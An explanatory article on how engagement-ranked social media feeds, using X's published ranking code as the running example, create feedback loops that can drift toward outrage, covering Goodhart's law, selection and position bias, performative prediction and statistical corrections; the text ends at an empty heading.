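# Feedback loops in engagement-ranked feeds and their drift toward outrage

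## How does a feed turn clicks into its own training data?

An engagement-ranked feed is a list of social media posts ordered by how likely the user is to react to each one. The software that chooses and orders the posts is called a recommender system. Engagement means the reactions the platform records: clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all rank by some mixture of these signals. The older chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.

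The feed ranks posts using predictions from a statistical model trained on past engagement. People can only engage with posts they see, and an earlier version of the model chose most of those posts. The model's rankings therefore shape the behaviour it is next trained on, which creates a feedback loop. Many critics of social media suspect that this loop pushes feeds toward outrage (anger at a perceived moral wrong) and toward ragebait, which is content made to provoke anger because anger brings engagement.

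Platforms came to this design gradually over two decades, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Early feeds showed posts from accounts the user had subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and in the newest feeds an algorithm picks posts with little regard to who follows whom. Twitter (now X) ran almost entirely on follows and retweets until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Even a ranker that only reorders posts from followed accounts has a lot of influence, because most people stop scrolling early. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

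Feeds rank posts by engagement because software can immediately record whether and how a user reacts to each post. A company may care about advertising revenue or whether people come back next month, but neither goal helps the software decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment.

### One request, from candidates to ranked list

X is the best running example because it has published much of its system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of the current version to 20 January 2026. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought that release did little to help anyone understand how X works. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026), published on a Russian security news site, reports that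 X added much of what was missing on 13 August, including the numerical ranking weights and the code that trains the model. Outsiders still can't confirm that X's servers run exactly this code, as readers noted in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

According to the README of X's code repository (X, 2026), when a user opens the app, the servers fetch their recent engagement history and list of followed accounts, then gather candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts held in memory, supplies posts from followed accounts. For posts from strangers, a retrieval model turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for every post in the global pool. The posts whose embeddings best match the user's, measured by a dot product, become candidates. Past engagement therefore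 influences which posts become candidates before ranking starts, and a post that retrieval misses never gets a score.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Only a tiny fraction of posts reach the user. In a 2023 engineering post excerpted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*, the company estimated the daily volume at roughly 500 million posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentator's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, one request gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and displays 35. The extra 15 are there to replace posts that later safety checks remove.

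The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. X adapted Phoenix from xAI's Grok-1. The model takes the user's engagement history and a batch of candidate posts as input. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it or follow its author, and how likely the user is to press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. X's README of May 2026 lists fifteen such predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code, including some of continuous quantities such as seconds of viewing. X designed the network so that its predictions for a post don't depend on the other posts in the batch.

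The last step is a weighted sum:

ranking score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The ranking system gives positive weights to actions such as likes and replies, and negative weights to actions such as blocks and reports. It then sorts the candidate posts by the resulting score to produce a first version of the feed.

X writes in the README that the transformer "does all the heavy lifting" and that the company has eliminated every hand-engineered feature. That fairly describes the predictions, but people at X choose the weights on those predictions and set them in a configuration file. Phoenix can learn from data how likely someone is to reply, but the training data can't determine how many likes a reply should be worth, because that is a decision about what the feed is for.

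### A worked example

In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and "not interested" −43.2. This example compares two posts competing for a place in one user's feed. One is a friend's holiday photo, which the user may well like but probably won't reply to. The other is an infuriating political post that few people like but rather more feel compelled to reply to. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the sum leaves out all other actions for simplicity.

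| Predicted action | Weight | Friendly post: probability | Contribution | Infuriating post: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0534** | | **0.1168** |

The infuriating post scores more than twice as high, even though the user is five times less likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it. Almost all of its score comes from the reply term. The two posts would tie if the predicted chance of "not interested" on the infuriating one rose from 0.001 to about 0.0025, or one viewing in 400. That is a small increase, so the negative weights can have a real effect on ranking. But someone angry enough to argue may not want to press "not interested".

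These weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, some people misread the weights and claimed that a single report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. The developers added an explanation to the code the next day. Antipov gives the average probability of a report as more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

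X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score. If the infuriating post comes from one of these accounts, its score drops to 0.0876, still well above the photograph's. When one author has several posts in the running, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another step spreads similar posts apart. The system also does a little exploration, showing some items the ranker would not have picked in order to learn about them. It can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

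One adjustment, a single line in a configuration file, does reverse the order in the example. When two people follow each other, their original posts get a reply weight of 20 in each other's feeds. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports a comment in which X's former head of product connected this boost with an effort to cut ragebait. If the photograph comes from such a friend, its reply term grows from 0.025 to 0.1 and its score rises to about 0.128, which puts it above the political post even though the predictions are the same.

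Platforms change their ranking weights often, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute piece on the 2023 code. It noted that Twitter's published file had already changed once since its release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases, a user named Mick tracked the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. By then the weight of a like was 0.708. With the December values and the reply weight still at 5, the friendly post would score about 0.068 and the infuriating one about 0.108. The infuriating post would still rank higher, but the gap would be a third smaller.

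### From the screen back to the model

As a user scrolls, every post that appears produces a record. AlgoMaster, a course site for engineers, writes the quantity a feed model predicts as P(click | u, p, shown), the probability that user u clicks on post p given that the post was shown. Each training example consists of the user's history, the post and a row of ones and zeros recording what the user did. That row exists only because the feed showed the post.

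Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions fit these rows. In the standard method, each prediction p gets a penalty of −log(p) if the user took the action and −log(1 − p) if not. Suppose the model predicts a reply with probability 0.03. If the user replies, the penalty is about 3.5, and the parameters shift so that similar posts get a higher prediction for similar users. If the user scrolls past, the penalty is about 0.03 and the parameters barely move. Over many examples, the total penalty is lowest when predictions match frequencies, so if users reply to 30 of every 1,000 posts of some kind, the best prediction for that kind is 0.03.

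A training row doesn't record why the user replied. "Congratulations" and "this is a disgrace" both appear as a 1 in the reply column. The model can learn to tell the two situations apart because the post's content and the user's history differ, but its target is the same in both, and the feed later multiplies its prediction by the same weight.

Behaviour also affects the ranking more quickly, without retraining, because Phoenix takes the user's recent engagement as an input. A reply this morning can change this afternoon's predictions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system may reuse a set of scored candidates for three minutes, after which a new request goes through retrieval and scoring again. If the user in the example answers the infuriating post, and the predicted chance of a reply to the next post like it rises from 0.03 to 0.04, that post's score goes from 0.117 to 0.167.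 The prediction may well be correct, since someone who has just argued about politics is probably more likely to do it again, so it is hard to dismiss this part of the loop as a malfunction.

Antipov reports that on X, a negative action affects ranking only when the post reached the person through the home feed. If members of a group chat open a shared link to mass-report a post, their reports shouldn't count in the same way. This is a sensible defence against organised campaigns, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that such reports might still have effects through moderation or training. The rule also means that the ranker learns what people dislike from posts it chose. A post that never appeared leaves no row in the data, which creates a separate statistical problem.

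### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A platform wants to know whether a post was worth the user's time or will bring the user back next month, but a click or a reply is the closest thing it can record immediately.

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote the shorter version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

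Part of the effect comes from selecting strongly on a noisy measure, and it occurs even if nobody tries to game the ranking. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the user and a gap, which covers everything that draws a reaction without being valuable, such as a misleading headline or an insult. The gap averages out across randomly chosen posts, but the post with the highest engagement out of several thousand will tend to have a large gap, because a large gap helps a post reach the top. If value and gap are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of the top post's lead over a typical post comes from the gap.

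People respond to targets, which makes things worse. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate before 2012. As a result, misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. The new target was harder to satisfy with a thumbnail alone, though it was still a proxy.

When the proxy is also the training input, optimizing for it can change the proxy itself. In a school that teaches to an exam, grades stop reflecting what pupils understand, which is the ordinary effect of Goodhart's law, but examiners still write next year's paper without reference to what this year's classes rehearsed. If the exam board instead drew each year's questions from whatever pupils practised most the year before, the teaching and the exam would influence each other, and both could move far from the subject while the grades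 looked excellent.

The current parameters of a feed's ranking model determine which posts appear, the posts that appear limit what behaviour the platform can record, and the recorded behaviour determines the model's next parameters. Because the log records replies but doesn't measure whether users valued the posts, a model could predict every reply perfectly without predicting what users value. Accuracy on the log is therefore weak evidence that a feed serves its users.

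The log does contain some evidence of what users value, though. Pressing "not interested" is a fairly direct signal, and the Knight Institute's piece on the 2023 code welcomed the high weight Twitter gave it, since users could improve their feeds with a little effort. X also sometimes places a survey in the feed. Both provide information that reply counts don't, but only about posts that users were shown.

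### Three cycles that share one ranker

People use "feedback loop" for at least three different processes in social media, and they often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The narrowest of the three cycles runs between the model and its data. The ranker selects posts, users react, and the reactions retrain the ranker. This cycle would run even if users' tastes never changed and creators (anyone who makes posts for a feed, whether a person, an organization or an AI model) kept posting as before. Only the model's representation of users would change. This is the feedback loop in the strict sense, and the other two cycles feed into it.

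Another feedback loop works by changing what users think. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes it with three variables: what users engage with, what the recommender shows, and what users think. A person engages more with some kinds of content than others, the recommender supplies more of those kinds, exposure shifts the person's beliefs or preferences, and the shifted preferences make the next round of engagement more selective. A more accurate model doesn't prevent this, because the behaviour it predicts is changing, partly in response to the feed. Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small and depend on context. They knew of no study with real users that had measured all three links consistently enough to join them into a closed loop. A group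 at DeepMind had modelled the full loop, but only in simulation.

The remaining cycle runs through creators. They can see which of their posts do well, and those who want an audience make more of the same. This changes the pool of candidates, so the feed would change even if the ranker's parameters and the audience's tastes stayed fixed. TikTok's ranker may have changed what people film in this way. According to the Knight Institute's essay, videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate there after the platform lifted its length restriction. The essay suggests that short videos do well because viewers more often watch them to the end, which the ranker treats as a strong signal.

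The same observation can fit several cycles. If angry posts make up a growing share of a feed, the model may have concentrated on a taste that users had all along, users may have become angrier, or creators may have learned to write angrier posts. These explanations call for different tests and remedies, and a platform directly controls only some of the links. As Stray and colleagues point out, engineers can change how engagement affects what people see. How exposure changes people's thinking, and how their thinking changes what they engage with, depends on psychology and society, and both users and creators will adjust whenever the ranker changes.

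## What goes wrong when a model learns from behaviour it caused?

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers usually design recommender systems as if the feed did not affect users' tastes or the supply of posts. Tastes may well change, but the loop would distort the feed even if only the model changed.

Suppose two posts would each get a click from 10% of the people who saw them. The feed shows each one ten times. Post A gets two clicks and post B gets none, so their observed click rates are 20% and 0%. A ranker that always picks the post with the higher observed rate will now show A. Over the next few hundred showings, A's observed rate falls to about 10%, its true rate. That is still higher than B's 0%, so the ranker never shows B again and never corrects its estimate of B's click rate.

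Bad luck like B's is common. A post with a true click rate of 10% has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in ten showings (0.9¹⁰), and a post with a 20% rate still has an 11% chance. These errors don't cancel out, because the ranker keeps showing the posts it overrates, which produces the data that brings those estimates down, but it stops showing the posts it underrates, so it never gets the data to correct them.

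More cautious estimates don't solve this. Suppose the ranker treats every new post as if it had already been shown ten times and clicked once. A's estimated click rate is then 3/20, or 15%, and B's is 1/20, or 5%. A's estimate will very probably drift down towards 10% without ever falling below 5%, so the ranker will keep showing A instead of B.

A model like X's Phoenix draws on similar posts and similar users instead of keeping a separate tally for each post, so ten unlucky showings wouldn't be enough to keep its prediction for one post low. But it can make the same mistake about a whole kind of post, or about one kind of post for one kind of user, if its prediction starts too low and the feed rarely shows the posts that would correct it.

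### Selection, position and popularity

B's disappearance is a case of selection bias, where the rows in the log aren't a representative sample of the rows that could have been there. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with film ratings. Horror fans would give every romance one star, and romance fans would give every horror film one star, but people rarely watch and rate films they expect to hate. Those one-star ratings are mostly missing, so the films look better liked than they are. A recommender introduces further selection bias by deciding which films people come across.

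Even among the posts people see, clicks depend on where each post appeared, an effect called position bias. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to pick posts they wanted to read. Everyone saw the same sets of posts, but in different orders. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people picked it by about 40%. It made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was, and few participants mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

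Behaviour on a live feed looks similar. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they built on the social network Bluesky that lists posts about research papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. Users were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never got higher than fifth. This wasn't an experiment, and users may be drawn to newer posts, but the chronological order rules out the explanation that a ranker had put the best posts on top. The effect can be smaller. *Performative Power* (2022), using figures from search advertising, puts the gain from moving an advert from the second slot to the first at 21%.

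If a model ignores position, its rankings produce clicks that seem to justify them. Suppose two equally good posts would each get clicks from 10% of users in the top slot. With the Reddit effect, the one placed lower gets about 6%. The model learns to predict 10% for the first post and 6% for the second, so it keeps them in that order. It would have kept the opposite order if it had started with that one.

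Popularity bias builds up over time. Items that do well early are shown more often, which produces more clicks and more data, and the recommender keeps favouring them over newer items it has little data on. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two film viewers. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. If the recommender happens to offer both of them a drama first, both rate it highly, so it offers more drama, and they rate that highly too. It ends up treating them as if they had the same tastes. The ratings it collected were all accurate, but it never recommended the horror or science fiction films that would have shown how the two viewers differ.

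### A simulated feed with fixed tastes

Real recommenders are hard to check for these errors because nobody knows what users would have thought of the items they didn't see. A simulation avoids this problem because the programmer sets everyone's tastes in advance. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users choosing from a catalogue that grew by ten items per round. Each user had fixed preferences and each item had fixed attributes. The better an item matched a user's preferences, the more utility the user got from it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

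In every round, each user consumed one item they hadn't had before. They chose the item with the highest value of

(utility the user could foresee) × (rank in the recommendations)^−0.8

On average, users could foresee 98% of an item's utility, so the recommender influenced them mainly through the order of the list. The formula gives the top item 3.6 times the weight of the fifth, close to the ratio Greenwood and Garg later found on Bluesky.

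Chaney and colleagues compared four kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item attributes to users, one used the choices of a user's friends, and one used matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from the pattern of who consumed what. For benchmarks, they added a random recommender and an ideal one that had access to the true utilities. They ran each recommender in two versions. In the single-training version, it trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for another 50. In the repeated version, it retrained in each of 90 rounds after ten start-up rounds.

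To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common score 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what ideal recommendations would produce.

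When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess grew over time without a corresponding gain in utility. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal generally made choices more like their nearest neighbour's. The harm was therefore uneven, and an average over all users would partly hide it.

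The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally consumption was spread across items (0 means all items are equally popular, and values near 1 mean a few items account for almost all consumption). Matrix factorization and attribute matching made users similar to about the same degree, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items.

Krauth and colleagues later cast doubt on part of this. They ran matrix factorization in a version of the same environment and added a control model that made its own recommendations but learned from randomly chosen items. Without a feedback loop, this model still made users even more alike than the looped model did. Some of the homogeneity may therefore come from matrix factorization itself, or from how much data the model has, rather than from the loop. In another environment, based on real film ratings, the loop did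 make users more alike. Learning from random items generally gave more accurate predictions in both environments, so the evidence that the loop makes a model less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it makes users more alike.

### Why offline tests miss the fault

Engineers normally test a model by training it on part of the log and checking its predictions against the rest. In the two-post example, a model that predicts 10% for A and 0% for B would do very well on this test, because nearly all the test rows would be showings of A.

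Schnabel and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They artificially filled in the missing entries in a set of film ratings, so that they knew every "true" rating, and then revealed only 5% of them. To imitate real users, they made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one. They then compared two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one. The other made the much less serious mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four.

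| Predictor | True average error (stars) | Error on the revealed ratings | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes one-star films for five-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes four-star films for five-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Measured on the revealed ratings, the worse predictor looked more than fifteen times better than the other. The last column comes from a correction explained below.

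More data from the same source wouldn't help, because it would have the same gaps. Chaney and colleagues add that tests on such data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced it. MovieLens, the source of many public datasets, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a person's tastes from the behaviour of other users. New methods of that type will therefore probably do well on its data. A fairer test needs some data that no recommender or user selected. Yahoo collected such data by asking 5,400 users of its music service to rate ten randomly chosen songs each.

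### Performative prediction

In the two-post example the model only affects which data exist. Through position, it also affects the outcomes themselves, since a video that the model expects people to watch gets a better place and more people watch it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Retraining then means repeating one step:

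θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is then the best fit to the data it produces.

One of their examples, about a biased coin, can be applied to a feed. Suppose viewers would finish 70% of comedy clips and 30% of lectures if predictions had no influence. The model predicts a finishing rate for each kind, and the feed promotes or demotes the videos accordingly, which shifts the actual rate by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. If the model starts by correctly predicting 70% for comedy, the actual rate rises to 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and the actual rate becomes 74.8%. With further retraining, the rates settle at 75% for comedy and 25% for lectures. Every prediction is then correct, but the data don't show that the model's influence moved each rate by five points.

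Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, measures how much the data shift when the parameters change. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and so how precisely a dataset determines the best model. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2.

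Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app has a similar problem if it sends every driver down the empty road, which then fills up. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem can't guarantee that retraining a model like Phoenix will converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the loss lacks this property, or when predictions strongly influence people, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find.

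Retraining can also converge on a bad model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces can't refute it. Another model might do better on the data it would itself produce, but nobody can find out without deploying it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. In one version, deploying a model with parameter θ yields the data point z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining replaces θ with 0.75θ, so θ shrinks towards zero. But the model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round of retraining increases the loss. The case is artificial and gives little evidence of how often real feeds converge on their worst model.

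"Better" in this theory only means a lower prediction error, which a model can achieve by changing what viewers do. In the video example, the model with the lowest error predicts that viewers will finish 83% of comedy clips, when they actually finish 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188, because it pushes finishing rates closer to 0% or 100%, where behaviour is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning. Users have no obvious reason to prefer either model.

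Hardt's more recent work is more optimistic. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts watch time. Actual watch time is the sum of a part that depends on the video's quality and a part equal to β times the prediction, where β now stands for the strength of the model's influence. If β is between 0 and 1, retraining settles at

predicted watch time = (part due to quality) / (1 − β)

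If β is the same for every video, this inflates all the predictions in the same proportion and doesn't change their order. Hardt also shows that retraining converges even when the influence is stronger, if the training procedure penalizes large predictions enough.

The order can change if promotion helps some videos more than others, which Hardt's equations allow. Suppose quality alone would earn one video four minutes and another three, with β at 0.2 for the better video and 0.5 for the worse one. They settle at five and six minutes, so the worse video ranks higher. The result also assumes that every item keeps some chance of appearing. Post B has none, so this kind of convergence can't help it.

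### Statistical remedies

The most common correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observation by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it would end up in the data. If a certain kind of viewer had a one in ten chance of seeing a video, each one who saw it counts as ten.

Suppose a platform wants to know how often users would click on a cooking video if everyone saw it. Half of its 1,000 users are keen cooks, who click on it 20% of the time, and the other half click 2% of the time, so the true average is 11%. The ranker mostly shows the video to the cooks.

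| Group | Users | Chance of seeing the video | Viewers | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen cooks | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **450** | **81** | | **110** |

The raw click rate is 81 out of 450, or 18%. The weighted estimate is 110 out of 1,000, which is the correct 11%.

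Weighting makes the estimate noisier. If the other users had only a 1% chance of seeing the video, about five of them would see it and each click would count as 100. Nine times out of ten, none of the five would click and the estimate would be 10%. Most of the rest of the time, one would click and the estimate would be 20%. The method is right on average but could be badly wrong in any particular log. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that overstating very small propensities can be worthwhile, because it reduces noise while adding a little bias. Weighting can't help if the propensity is zero, because the log then has no rows to weight.

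Schnabel and colleagues also used the weights to train a model, and tested it on randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, collected from 290 online workers, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. They had to estimate the propensities in both cases, and for the songs this required setting aside a small part of the random ratings. A platform can record the probability of showing each item instead of estimating it, but if its ranker simply sorts by score, those probabilities are all zero or one.

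Randomized exploration creates the missing probabilities. In the two-post example, the ranker could give B one in every twenty showings. After 2,000 showings, B would have appeared about 100 more times and received around ten clicks, enough to bring its estimate to 9%. The feed loses no clicks if B is as good as A. If B's true rate is 2%, the feed loses 0.4 clicks per 100 showings, a modest loss in exchange for learning B's rate.

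Exploration across a whole platform takes a great many showings. Giving each of Twitter's estimated 500 million daily posts ten trial showings would use five billion showings a day, and ten are too few to distinguish a good post from a poor one. Recommending everything at random would remove the feedback entirely, but Krauth and colleagues reject this because the recommendations would be too poor. Position bias also makes trial results harder to interpret. If exploration puts a post around fifteenth place, as X's can, a lack of clicks may only mean that few people scrolled that far. Measuring this bias takes a lot of traffic too. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that comparing neighbouring positions far down the results would have taken unreasonably long.

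Krauth and colleagues propose a causal adjustment that deals with the loop more directly. In their model, past behaviour affects the next recommendation only through the preferences the system has inferred so far. They therefore weight each new observation by the inverse of the probability of that recommendation given those preferences. The platform can calculate this probability. Many systems never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the probability drops to zero after the first time. For those items, the method reuses the person's reaction from the earlier round.

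The method worked fairly well in simulations. In one benchmark it reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. A model trained on random items still did better in most of the other tests. The method requires every user to have had some chance of being shown every item at some point. It also assumes that a person's reaction to an item stays the same over time and doesn't depend on what else they see in that round. The last assumption is a strong one for a feed, where the surrounding posts affect how much attention a post gets.

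All of these methods improve predictions of behaviour, but even perfect predictions can leave the order of a feed unchanged. If the infuriating political post from the earlier example really has a 3% chance of a reply, weighting and exploration won't change that figure, and the post will still outrank the holiday photo. Removing bias from the predictions doesn't change what they measure, so a platform that wants to rank by something other than engagement has to change the objective.

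## When does the loop grow without limit, and when does it settle?

Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes, but real tastes can change. Someone who watches a few chess videos may grow to enjoy chess and click on more of it. Whether they end up with a mild hobby or a feed of almost nothing but chess depends on how much each exposure increases their interest and on what reduces it.

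*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number, m, which is positive if the user likes the item, negative if they dislike it and zero if they are indifferent. An item can be a single post or a whole category, such as political arguments. When the recommender shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−m), which is 50% when m is 0, 88% when m is 2 and 99% when m is 5. A click raises m by a small amount, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount.

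Interests degenerate, in this theory, if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Write μ₀ for the list of a user's interests at the start, μₜ for the list after t steps, and ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ for the distance between them. Jiang and colleagues define two versions, both of which must hold with probability 1:

- weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞
- strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

Under weak degeneracy, a user's interests eventually drift past any given limit but may keep returning within it, whereas under strong degeneracy they eventually stay beyond it.

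If the recommender keeps showing an item, weak degeneracy occurs as long as interest above some level always has a chance of rising and interest below that level always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires a maximum size for each change in interest, and that interest already very high or very low keeps moving further in the same direction by at least some fixed amount on average.

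The user's interest, m, is a score that can grow without limit. As it grows, the probability of a click approaches 100%, so the user's reaction becomes closer and closer to automatic.

### A single item

Suppose a feed has one item and each step has size d. The expected change in interest after one showing is

d × P(click) − d × P(no click) = d × tanh(m/2)

The function tanh is zero at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and −1 for large negative ones. The expected change therefore has the same sign as m, so interest tends to move away from zero, whether it starts as a slight liking or a slight dislike.

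With d = 0.1, a user who starts at m = 0.2 has a 55% chance of clicking. The expected change in m is only 0.01 at that point, compared with 0.076 when m reaches 2, so luck matters a lot early on. This user has about a 74% chance of becoming a devoted fan and a 26% chance of ending up never clicking. If the steps were ten times smaller, a few unlucky showings would matter less, and the chance of becoming a fan would be about 98%.

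Now add something that pulls interest back, such as boredom or a competing hobby. If interest also loses a fraction k of its value at each step, then

expected change = d × tanh(m/2) − k × m

When m is close to zero, tanh(m/2) is almost exactly m/2, so the expected change is about (d/2 − k) × m. If k is greater than d/2, a small liking shrinks and the user drifts back to indifference. If k is less than d/2, zero is unstable and the liking grows. With d = 0.1, the threshold for k is 0.05.

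| Pull (k) | Where interest settles | Chance of a click there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | Approaches 100% or 0% |
| 0.01 | 10 or −10 | Above 99.9% or below 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 3.02 or −3.02 | 95% or 5% |
| 0.045 | 1.17 or −1.17 | 76% or 24% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 50% |

Chance still moves interest around these points, but any steady pull of this kind rules out limitless growth, because the pull gets stronger as m grows while the push never exceeds d. Models of runaway sexual selection depend on a similar balance between push and pull. For a feed, the level at which interest settles matters more than whether it settles at all, because a user who settles at a 95% chance of clicking on political arguments isn't much better off than one whose interest grows forever.

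### Which recommenders speed it up

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and a recommender that showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interests moved fastest when the recommender always chose the items that shifted interest most per showing. They moved second fastest when it knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five. They moved more slowly under Thompson sampling and UCB, two learning algorithms that mix exploration with popular choices, and slowest under random recommendations. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed to five items. More accurate predictions of what users like now can therefore speed up the drift.

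A little exploration, in the form of random noise, made the perfectly informed recommender shift the user's interests faster, because it found items that hooked the user more quickly than their original favourites. More noise slowed the shift down again.

Adding new items helped more. When the catalogue gained five items per step, as many as the user saw, interests stopped growing without limit under the random recommender and both learning algorithms, but not under the two recommenders with perfect information. Social media feeds constantly gain new posts, but many belong to existing categories. If someone likes political arguments in general, new ones won't weaken that interest.

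The simulation's designers drew each item's step at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items had negative steps. With a negative step, clicking makes the user like the item less, and the formula above pulls interest back towards zero on average. The designers seem to have overlooked this form of boredom, because they wrote that interest in every item would go to plus or minus infinity.

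Random changes of mood don't stop the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, let clicks depend on interest plus unbiased noise, and showed that interest still grows without limit once the recommender has settled on a fixed set of items. Losing interest does stop it. Suppose that at each step there is a probability q that the user's interest resets to a random starting value, which is zero on average. Expected interest then stays below

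average step × (1/q − 1)

The average step in their simulation was 0.005. If a reset happens once every 100 steps, expected interest stays below about 0.5, where the user clicks 62% of the time. If it happens once every 1,000 steps, the limit is almost 5, where the user clicks 99% of the time. The limit depends on how often people lose interest compared with how often they see the item, and heavy users see a lot of posts between resets.

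### Preference amplification

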